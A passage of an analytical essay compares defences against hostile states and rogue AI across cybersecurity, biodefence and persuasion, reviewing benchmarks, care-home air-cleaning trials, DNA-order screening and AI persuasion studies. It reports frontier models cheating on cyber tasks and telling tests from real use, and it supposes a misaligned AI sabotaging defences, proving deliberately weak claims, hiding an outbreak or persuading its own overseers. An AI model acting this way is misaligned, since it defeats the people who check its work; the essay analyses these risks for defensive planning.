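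This is consistent with AISI's result, because "hardened" can describe anything from a well-configured office network to a product that specialists have spent years trying to break. Most hospitals and water companies are presumably closer to the office network.

### What changes when something fights back

*CyberPersistBench* (2026) measured the effect of defences more directly. It tested whether AI agents that had already broken into a system could keep their access, running the same 128 tasks with the system's built-in security controls off and then on. The controls at least halved every agent's success rate, cutting it by 13.3–29.7 percentage points to 5.5–13.3 per cent.

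The agents often mistook a blocked action for an ordinary error and failed to adapt. A more capable model might not make that mistake, so the controls' advantage could shrink.

Halving the number of successful attacks doesn't necessarily halve the loss. Suppose an AI tries to break into 20 power companies, and each attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time without good controls and 10 per cent of the time with them. The controls reduce the average number of break-ins from six to two. But if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one break-in falls only from nearly 100 per cent to 88 per cent. Hardening therefore protects better against a state that wants to black out a whole country than against a rogue AI that needs only one unguarded place to run.

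#### AI defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had AI agents defend four networks against attacks by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On two of them, with 6 and 30 machines, the attacker had an hour to collect "flags", hidden markers that stand for stolen data. On the other two, the researchers counted the machines it controlled. The table shows the results when Claude Opus 4.6 also defended.

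| Network | No defender | With AI defenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 with one machine defended; 0 with all defended |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 with one machine defended; 0 with all defended |
| Technology company | 11 machines in about 4 hours | 6 machines in about 12 hours |
| Health provider and government agency | 16 machines in about 48 hours over five sessions | 0 machines |

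Defending a single machine achieved little, because the attacker went around it. In one case the attacker collected more flags than with no defender, which suggests that these results vary a lot by chance.

Defending everything worked, but on the 30-machine network the defenders did it by making every server unreachable. A hospital that protected its records this way would lose access to them. At the technology company, the defender changed the staff's passwords but left factory-set ones on the monitoring equipment. The attacker still gained control of the central system but took about three times as long, which would give human staff more time to notice.

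The defenders also had advantages that real ones might lack. In the two tests that counted how many machines the attacker controlled, they had a 30-minute head start, full maps of the network and administrator access to every machine. A smaller model defending the technology company detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude did, but it then locked itself out, and the attacker took as many machines as it had with no defender. The lead researchers' company, Alias Robotics, develops such agents.

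Requiring defenders to keep the service running affects the results of other experiments too. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), from the same company, cites 23 contests between AI attackers and defenders in which the defenders patched 54.3 per cent of the flaws and the attackers gained entry in 28.3 per cent of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant when a defence counted only if it kept the service available and stopped every intrusion.

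*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) found that neither side had a general advantage, and that which did better depended on the software, the AI system and the type of flaw. The study gave AI agents paired tasks in five software environments, in which an attacker had to exploit a flaw and a defender had to repair it. The tasks included flaws that developers had not yet fixed or made public, to reduce the chance that a model had seen the answer.

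Defence requires noticing attacks as well as repairing known flaws. Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a test by the security company Simbian in which 11 leading models searched realistic activity records for signs of an attack. None passed without substantial help. The test dates from April, so newer models may do better.

Defenders also have to act on their alerts. Starks (2026) reported in August, in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, that the American cyber agency CISA had human testers attack a water facility and a government organisation. The testers gained initial access to both. The water facility quickly isolated them, while the government organisation failed to act on its alerts. A faster AI attacker would leave defenders less time to respond, whether or not a state had sent it.

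### Project Glasswing

Defenders could benefit from getting the best models first. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it withheld the model from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access so that they could secure important software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that access went to a few major technology companies. Hospitals and water suppliers could still benefit, but only once they had installed those companies' software repairs.

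In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* It concluded that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend. It reached this conclusion despite some sceptics pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, because companies reported many more flaws after Glasswing began but were also spending much more on looking for them.

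This difference matters for the balance between attackers and defenders. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that a flaw may not enable an attack, since the faulty code may never run in the real system or may give an attacker nothing useful. An attacker has to turn a flaw into a working attack, whereas a developer can often fix it without knowing whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview therefore advanced most clearly in the skill that attackers need more, turning flaws into working attacks. Defenders also benefit from this skill, because a working attack helps them decide which flaws to fix first and check whether a repair holds.

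The head start is also short. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned that the new figure was not a forecast of when open-weight models would match Mythos Preview. But if the gap stays near that range, developers have a few months to repair old software before anyone with the hardware can search it for flaws with a comparable model that has no safeguards.

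### Whether defence wins in the long run

Buterin's optimism about cybersecurity depends on developers using AI to search their software for vulnerabilities before they release it. They have the full source code and as much time as their budget allows, so an attacker with the same AI should find little that they missed. If they also fix what they find, each release has fewer vulnerabilities, and attackers have to wait for a better model.

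When a better model arrives, every program already in use becomes worth searching again for vulnerabilities. Developers can find and fix these before attackers exploit them if they get the model first, but only in software that they still maintain and that customers can update.

CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* lists some of the places where this is hardest: old networks and industrial control systems in water and electric utilities, small businesses, and open-source projects that may lack the money for repairs. CSIS wants private companies and the government to provide tools, funding and expertise. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for long-standing weaknesses that AI can now uncover. The centre expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

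#### The wait for a patch

Publishing a repair can temporarily increase the risk to anyone who does not install it, because attackers learn that a flaw exists. Suppose a utility installs updates every 90 days, so that a new repair waits 45 days on average. If attackers need 30 days to build a working attack, the utility is exposed for an average of 20 days per flaw. If they need 15 minutes, it is exposed for an average of almost 45 days, more than twice as long.

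The 15-minute figure comes from Siemens Energy, which sells equipment to utilities and so has an interest in making the gap sound alarming. Its article in POWER Magazine, *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), contrasts that figure with the months that utilities take to recover, which is different from the time they take to install patches. Good public data on how long utilities and hospitals take to install security updates is scarce, so both sides lack important evidence.

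After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that the risk had changed. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. Exposing less is more realistic than fast patching for a water company with 20-year-old controllers. The company may be unable to update them without stopping the pumps, or may have no updates to install if the manufacturer has closed, but it can still disconnect them from the internet and keep staff who know how to work the valves by hand.

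Stolen passwords are a separate problem, since even flawless software will admit someone with the right password. In the summer of 2026, several companies' models reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. (A later section describes the best-known case, the intrusion at Hugging Face.) Limiting permissions and requiring a physical device to log in help more against such attacks than fixing bugs does.

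According to Martin's article, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can let an AI experiment on someone else's network and accept that it may break something, but a power company can't take that risk with its own network. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether Chismon is right. By September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. That could mean defenders are keeping up, or that attackers have been slow to adopt the new models.

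The long-run claim is plausible for software that a well-funded developer writes, searches for flaws and updates automatically. For a municipal waterworks, the long run may not arrive until it replaces its equipment, and AI systems could become too capable for resilience to help well before then.

### When the repairer is also an AI

Finding and fixing flaws on this scale requires AI, so a defender has to decide how far to trust its own tools. This decision matters more if the danger is misalignment, because misaligned AI systems might sabotage the defences they build, as Demski argued about *AI 2027*.

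AISI tested five leading models on cyber tasks with clear rules, and all of them broke the rules in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 per cent for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. These were attack tasks, but a model that took similar shortcuts in repair work might make a security test pass without fixing the flaw, even without deliberate sabotage. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a trial is weaker evidence than it used to be.

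One safeguard is for people to check the AI's work. In a British government pilot, AI searched departments' software for flaws. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* reports that the departments validated the findings and fixed all the critical flaws, with human experts responsible for both steps. This is reassuring at the scale of a pilot, but human checking becomes the bottleneck when AI produces repairs faster than experts can read them.

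#### Machine-checked proof

Formal verification reduces how much people have to check. It starts with a precise statement of what a program must never do, such as reading memory outside the area set aside for it. An AI or a person then writes a proof that the program satisfies the statement, and separate software, called a proof checker, examines every step. If any step fails, the checker rejects the proof, whether or not its writer was trustworthy.

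A valid proof can cover every possible input to a function, even when there are too many to test. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion. Trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

The main obstacle to formal verification has been labour. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce the labour required. Many programs reuse the same open-source libraries, so verifying one library could remove a weakness from many products.

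Each proof covers only the specific claim proved. For example, a proof might show that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided that they run one task at a time. It would not cover larger inputs, programs that run several tasks at once, or wrong answers that involve no memory error. A utility's own software might also use the library in ways that the test programs do not. An attacker could still log in with a stolen password, even if the library had no flaws.

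The defender still has to trust the checker, the hardware and the match between the proved statement and what people want. An AI trying to leave a way in could not get a false proof past a sound checker, but it could choose to prove a true statement that is slightly too weak. For basic properties such as memory safety, the statement can be short enough for several people to read and debate, which is much less work than auditing all the code. To prove that a control system will never let a turbine run too fast, engineers would also have to describe the turbine correctly.

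## Biodefence against a state's pathogen and a rogue AI's

An air filter is a much simpler defence than a machine-checked proof. It traps the particles that carry a virus whether the virus came from a hostile state, a rogue AI or an animal, and it works even if nobody has an AI they can trust. Other biological defences depend more on who the attacker is, because they work by restricting its access to materials or by deterring it.

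| Defence | How much it depends on the attacker |
| --- | --- |
| Clean indoor air and respirators | Not at all. They remove particles from the air people breathe. |
| Early detection, testing and vaccines | Very little, unless the attacker can tamper with laboratories or their data. |
| Screening of DNA orders | Heavily. A state can make its own DNA, but a rogue AI without a laboratory has to get it from someone. |
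| Fear of the disease coming back | Almost entirely. A state has a population to protect, and an AI may not. |

### Buterin's eighteenfold cut

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin estimates that defenders could cut airborne transmission ten- to twentyfold. He combines three rough guesses: better air cuts transmission by a factor of 4, tests that immediately tell infected people they need to quarantine cut it by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways cuts it by a factor of 1.5. If the three effects are independent, the combined reduction is 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18-fold.

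Epidemiologists measure how easily a disease spreads by the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. If defences push that number below 1, the outbreak shrinks. For measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, it is usually put at 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut would lower it to between 0.7 and 1.0, so measles would die out or at worst hold steady, and Buterin concluded that his measures would stop every existing airborne disease. But with a tenfold cut, the low end of his range, each measles case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 people and the outbreak would grow.

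The estimate also assumes that the measures are in place everywhere. Suppose each measure independently covers only half of the occasions when the disease could spread. Better air then leaves 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 0.625, of the original transmission, testing leaves 0.667, and the immune boost leaves 0.833. Together they leave about 0.35, so transmission falls 2.9-fold instead of eighteenfold, and each measles case infects about four to six people.

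Once the devices work roughly as well as Buterin assumes, widening their use matters more than improving them. Even if all three measures worked perfectly wherever people used them, half coverage would still let through 0.5³, or an eighth, of transmission. Buterin's imperfect versions would do better with wider use, cutting transmission tenfold at about 88 per cent coverage.

The total cut also depends on where the gaps are. If half of these occasions get all three protections and the other half get none, perhaps because only well-funded offices and hospitals buy them, the cut is only 1.9-fold.

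### Trials of cleaner air

In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus in the air depends on how fast ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light remove it. If fresh air replaces the room's air once an hour, cutting the amount of virus to a quarter takes extra cleaning equivalent to three more air changes an hour. Cleaning the air does much less to protect two people talking face to face, because they breathe each other's air before any device can clean it.

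Trials in care homes have found benefits much smaller than fourfold. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, tested ultraviolet devices in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four Australian homes. Paired areas took turns having the devices on for six weeks at a time, for more than two years. Residents caught 227 respiratory infections with the devices on and 248 with them off. The infection rate was 9 per cent lower with the devices on, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. An analysis of the weekly trend found a statistically significant fall of 12.2 per cent, but the researchers added that analysis after the pandemic forced them to extend the trial.

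The devices did not cover bedrooms. If they cut transmission fourfold where they were installed, a 9 per cent fall overall would mean that only about 12 per cent of infections happened there. Alternatively, the devices may have been much less effective.

Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, did include bedrooms. They randomly assigned English care homes to receive portable filters or carry on as usual, and followed 1,158 residents in 91 homes. Residents averaged 0.99 infections per winter with filters and 1.04 without. The adjusted rate was 8 per cent lower with filters, but the uncertainty range went from 36 per cent lower to 33 per cent higher. A fourfold cut in transmission should reduce infections by about 75 per cent, which is far outside the uncertainty range of either trial.

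Critics said the filters were too weak. CIDRAP News' *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes* reports that Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech independently calculated that the filters cleaned each room's air only once or twice an hour. The CDC, the American public health agency, recommends five times an hour. Allen and Marr also suspected that staff had often left the filters off. The second criticism is less convincing, because staff reported using the bedroom filters on a median of 97 per cent of days. However, that figure does not show how many hours a day the filters ran.

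Hay and colleagues doubted that residents would have accepted stronger filters, which are noisier and make rooms colder. Inventing a quieter filter might therefore be very useful, because people would leave it running at full strength. The price is not prohibitive. Hay and colleagues estimated that 15 filters would cost about £10,275 per home over five years, or up to £154 million for all care homes in England.

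Far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that is safe for skin and eyes within exposure limits, can clean the air while people are in the room. In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) compared 12 Danish care homes with 635 residents. Hospital-treated infections were 88 per cent lower in the home with lamps only in its common rooms. They were 31 per cent lower in the home that also had lamps in bedrooms, but that difference was not statistically significant.

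These results are hard to believe as they stand. More lamps should not be less effective. Only one home had each arrangement, so any other difference between the two homes could explain the gap. The homes were not assigned at random, the count included urinary infections, and one of the organisations behind the study makes the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and want a randomised trial.

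A French trial should give a more reliable answer for conventional ultraviolet light. According to its protocol, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, researchers put 848 devices in 12 nursing homes and hid filters inside some of them to block the ultraviolet light, so staff and residents cannot tell which devices are working. The homes swapped between working and blocked devices after the first winter, and the second period ran until April 2026.

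Results from schools are mixed but slightly more encouraging. Sun, Haghnazari and colleagues (2025), in *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools*, analysed air from 200 American classrooms given either real purifiers or identical-looking ones with no filter. The real purifiers did not significantly reduce the odds of high exposure to viruses, but rooms with them had about a third fewer kinds of virus. The review *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools* cites a randomised trial in 95 Italian classrooms in which purifiers cut absence by 11 per cent.

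A fourfold cut may still be possible, since none of the randomised trials combined strong air cleaning with coverage of most of the places where people meet. But their results are a reason not to use Buterin's 4 for the kind of equipment that institutions actually install. If better air achieved only a 1.1-fold cut, roughly what the Australian trial suggests, and his other two guesses were right, the total reduction would be about 5-fold instead of 18-fold. Each measles case would then infect between 2.4 and 3.6 people.

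### Detection, respirators and vaccines

Testing can achieve Buterin's factor of 3 only if infected people learn they are infected soon enough to stay away from others. In care homes, results often come much too late for that. CTV News' *Rapid on site testing at LTC homes could prevent 8000 ER visits* reports that many Canadian homes wait days for the results of virus tests. Rapid tests exist for some common infections, and using them more widely would help with those, but a new pathogen would first need its own test.

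Someone also has to detect the new pathogen. Standard PCR tests detect only genetic sequences chosen in advance, but sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in a sample of sewage or air, so it can reveal a virus that nobody was looking for.

The more of each sample a laboratory sequences, the earlier it can detect a new virus. Suppose one in every 10 million genetic fragments in a city's sewage comes from the virus. Reading 10 million fragments would find one on average, which is easy to miss or dismiss, while reading a billion would find about 100. The extra sequencing could be well worth paying for, because if cases double every five days, raising the alarm two weeks earlier means about a seventh as many people are infected by then.

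Sun and colleagues found at least one virus in 98.5 per cent of 532 air samples from American classrooms, and as many as 13 in a single classroom. Air sampling clearly picks up respiratory viruses, but a monitoring system would have to distinguish a dangerous new one from many ordinary ones. The study tested for 19 known viruses in samples that each took a week to collect, so it does not show how quickly sequencing would detect an unknown pathogen.

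Respirators help before anyone has identified the disease. Under American workplace rules, a well-fitted N95 respirator is rated to cut what its wearer inhales tenfold. But people who wear one for only half of their exposure cut the total they inhale by just 1.8-fold. A national stockpile therefore has to be large enough, and the respirators comfortable enough, for nurses, grocery workers and power-plant operators to wear them through whole shifts.

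Vaccines take longer. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine about nine weeks later. British regulators did not authorise the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first to complete large trials, until December. Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted a target of 100 days. AI may speed up vaccine design, but most of those 11 months went on trials and manufacturing.

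Shortening the trials is also riskier if a misaligned AI designed the vaccine. As Demski argued about *AI 2027*, such an AI could deliberately produce a poor defence, and a large trial is one of the few ways people could find out.

Slowing the disease makes a fast vaccine far more valuable. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every five days would pass 100 million cases in 100 days. If clean air and respirators stretched the doubling time to ten days, it would reach about 100,000. A 100-day vaccine could then still protect almost everyone, if factories could make enough of it and clinics could deliver it.

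### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers for vaccine research, diagnostics and many other uses. The think tank IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* calls this supply the most effective place to stop biological threats, because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on it. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* distinguishes two checks a supplier can make. One compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens, and the other establishes whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

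Neither check does much against a state that can make DNA in its own laboratories. They could be much more useful against a rogue AI that has to buy through people, who may fear prosecution even if the AI does not. This benefit would last only until the AI had its own laboratories. In the earlier model, screening has a low *a* and possibly a high *b*, so it is closer to a specialised defence against rogue AI than to a shared one. It also protects against terrorists and careless researchers, so a government does not have to believe in rogue AI to want it.

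Screening is also a second barrier if AI models' safeguards fail or, as with a rogue AI, no longer apply. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

#### How well the software works

Screening software performs well on ordinary sequences. The American standards agency NIST sent developers a test set without saying which sequences were dangerous. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool flagged more than 95 per cent of the dangerous ones, and at least 97 per cent of all its answers were right.

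*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), published in Science, reported that existing screening software had missed thousands of sequences redesigned by AI, which were harder to detect than the originals. The researchers gave four commercial screening systems more than 75,000 AI-generated variants of known dangerous proteins, according to the news site heise online. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, explains that some tools had been unreliable and that developers improved them during the project. Afterwards, the tools detected an average of 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work like the originals.

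This result is encouraging because defenders found the weakness and repaired much of it before publishing. But the 97 per cent is an average across tools, and the study judged which variants were likely to work by computer prediction, not laboratory tests. The figure also applies only to the AI design tools used in that study. Later tools may produce sequences that are harder to recognise, so developers will have to keep repeating the exercise.

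#### How many suppliers use it

Unscreened orders are a bigger problem than software errors. If suppliers screen 80 per cent of orders with software that catches 97 per cent of dangerous ones, they catch about 78 per cent of all dangerous orders. Perfect software would raise this only to 80 per cent, while screening 95 per cent of orders with the existing software would raise it to about 92 per cent. These figures assume that dangerous orders are spread evenly among suppliers, which is optimistic.

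IFP estimates that about 80 per cent of suppliers need to screen before the risk falls meaningfully. It argues that incomplete coverage can still deter people if they cannot tell which suppliers screen. Actual coverage may be far lower. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening, though others may screen without saying so. IFP concludes that two decades of voluntary measures have not achieved enough.

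The United States tightened its rules on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must check customers, screen orders with NIST-verified software, and report suspicious ones. Benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from more for up to five years.

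The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it does not bind privately funded buyers. That is a serious gap in defending against a rogue AI, because people who buy materials for it, perhaps without knowing that they are working for an AI, may have no federal grant to lose. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the rest of the market. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

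American rules could also influence suppliers abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that foreign companies might adopt screening to keep access to American customers. This could spread screening faster than a treaty would, though suppliers with no American customers would have little reason to change.

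### An attacker that does not fear infection

A state has a strong reason not to release a contagious pathogen that could spread to its own people. In the model, this fear lowers *p*, the probability of an attack, rather than raising *a*. The fear weakens if the state believes it can vaccinate its population first. A large biodefence programme could therefore worry a rival, which might suspect the country of preparing to survive its own attack. Clean air in schools looks less threatening than a secret vaccine stockpile, so openness about what a programme contains should help reassure rivals.

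A rogue AI cannot catch the disease, but a severe pandemic could still destroy it while it depends on people to run power stations and repair servers, according to RAND's extinction study. Once robots could do that work, the AI would lose this reason for restraint, and governments would have to rely on defences that limit the damage or make an attack unlikely to succeed.

### Attacks that get past these defences

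Several pathogens released at once would strain some defences more than others. Filters and respirators would work against all the airborne ones. Buterin argued that widespread sequencing would also detect a combined attack, including one using chemicals that are dangerous only in combination. However, sequencing reads genetic material, so it would not reveal the chemicals. Detection also wouldn't add factories, clinics or hospital beds. If a country can make and test one new vaccine in 100 days, four pathogens could leave it choosing which vaccine to make first.

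Some biological threats do not spread through indoor air. An attack on crops can cause hunger without infecting anyone, and cleaning the air in buildings would not prevent it. Governments could extend surveillance to farms and keep a wider variety of crops, but the most direct protection is the same food reserve that would help a country endure a shutdown. Buterin's argument about disease also excludes mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules.

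Early warning is most vulnerable when the attacker controls the system that provides it. An AI that ran a country's sequencing network could hide an outbreak, or raise so many false alarms that officials stopped responding. A rival's hackers could try the same, but an AI that health officials had put in charge would not have to break in. Separate laboratories could store part of each sample and retest some at random, and doctors could report unusual illnesses through a separate channel. Similar checks would be sensible for suppliers that use AI to decide which customers may buy dangerous sequences.

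## Safeguards against persuasion by foreign states and by AI systems

An AI that runs a country's disease monitoring could hide an outbreak without tampering with the data if it persuaded officials that there was nothing to worry about. Advocates of epistemic safeguards want to protect people's judgement against both this kind of persuasion and foreign propaganda, but the two dangers differ from each other more than two releases of the same virus do.

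A foreign state that wants to sway public opinion usually has to reach many people. It uses fake accounts, imitation news sites and doctored videos, which researchers can find and expose. A misaligned AI may need to persuade only a few people, such as the engineer who decides whether it has passed a safety test or the minister who decides whether it may run the power grid. These people may already consult it at work, in conversations that nobody else sees.

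Some cases fall between persuasion by foreign states and persuasion by AI systems. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a so-called "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite the episode to illustrate the common fear that whoever controls a popular chatbot could quietly steer what millions of users believe. Such steering would reach an audience as large as a foreign state's, but through an assistant that people chose for themselves.

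### Persuasion in experiments

Two large studies of AI persuasion appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025. In the first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. On average, their ratings moved 9.4 points further than those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. In one follow-up, about two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

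The researchers also varied the models and their instructions. Accuracy in the table is the share of a model's factual claims that checkers rated mostly accurate.

| Change to the AI | Persuasion, in points | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times the computing power in training | +1.6 | Higher, if later training stays the same |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted persuasiveness (open-weight models) | +2.3 | 2 points lower |
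| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 | 10 to 16 points lower in the most persuasive models |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | About 13 points lower |

Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. The number of factual claims a model made mattered much more. The claims didn't have to be false, and one model became no more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to make facts up. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, suspects that a model pushed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). So a defender who corrected every false claim would probably remove only part of the effect.

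An attacker doesn't need the best model. Choosing a small open-weight model's replies by their predicted persuasiveness raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of an older version of GPT-4o.

In the *Nature* study, chatbots campaigned for candidates in real elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the 2,306 American participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the American effects were weaker a month later and that the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote.

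#### AI against skilled people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and it beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

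Speed explains much of this. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The limit reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, or nearly a third.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which may be no effect. This fading is a serious handicap for a state trying to change public opinion, because it has to keep repeating its message. It matters less for an AI trying to get an engineer to sign a test report, because the engineer only has to stay convinced until the report is signed.

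It is unclear how well these results predict whether someone will sign. Participants in the *Nature* and *Science* studies rated opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a set of experiments with 14,779 people, found no correlation between AI's effect on attitudes and its effect on actions such as signing petitions. But AI did get people to act. In the contest with canvassers, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

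### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

All these participants were in conversations meant to persuade them. Velez and colleagues tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for everyday tasks, first for four weeks to get used to it and then for eight more. During those eight weeks, some participants' chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

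The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that, if the question had been on a ballot, the covert method would have shifted 1 per cent of votes and the open conversation 21 per cent. The 1 per cent estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had picked one that could come up often and added features that encouraged talk about the economy. This only partly explains the small effect. Even among people who did hear the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068, because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained case.

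Compared with the others, the participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, although they trusted and used it about as much. A company that tried harder to persuade its customers would presumably alienate more of them.

This is reassuring about elections, although the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade, and the participants knew they were in a study. It is much less reassuring about the people who supervise an AI. The covert chatbot had to wait for someone to mention the economy, but an engineer who asks an AI to explain its own test results has already raised the subject on which a misaligned AI would have reason to mislead. The engineer also expects a long, detailed answer full of facts. None of these experiments tested an AI that was trying to win over its own overseers, but that conversation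 looks more like the open one than the covert one.

### How far foreign campaigns have reached

Foreign states already use AI in influence campaigns, though most of these campaigns reach few people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two sets of accounts, likely from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and make images. One set blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response, and the company put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks campaigns by how far they spread beyond the accounts that started them.

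A Russian campaign did somewhat better. It promoted a supposed think tank with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia, and 34 of the 36 articles investigators sampled from the think tank's website were copies of other people's work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that typical posts got few views, but several Telegram channels each had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of the third category, which covers campaigns on several platforms that show some sign of reaching real audiences.

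These figures come from a company reporting on the misuse of its own product and cover only the campaigns it caught. Other campaigns have reached more people. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused a Senate candidate in Texas of misconduct. More than 850,000 people saw it within a day, before X suspended the account. Researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a group linked to Russia. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation by the next morning.

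Nobody knows how many votes the video changed, and view counts don't measure persuasion. Still, the case shows how the two channels can combine. The group may not have been targeting the chatbots. It published a false story online before any reliable source had written about it, and the chatbots repeated it to people who would never have followed a Russian account.

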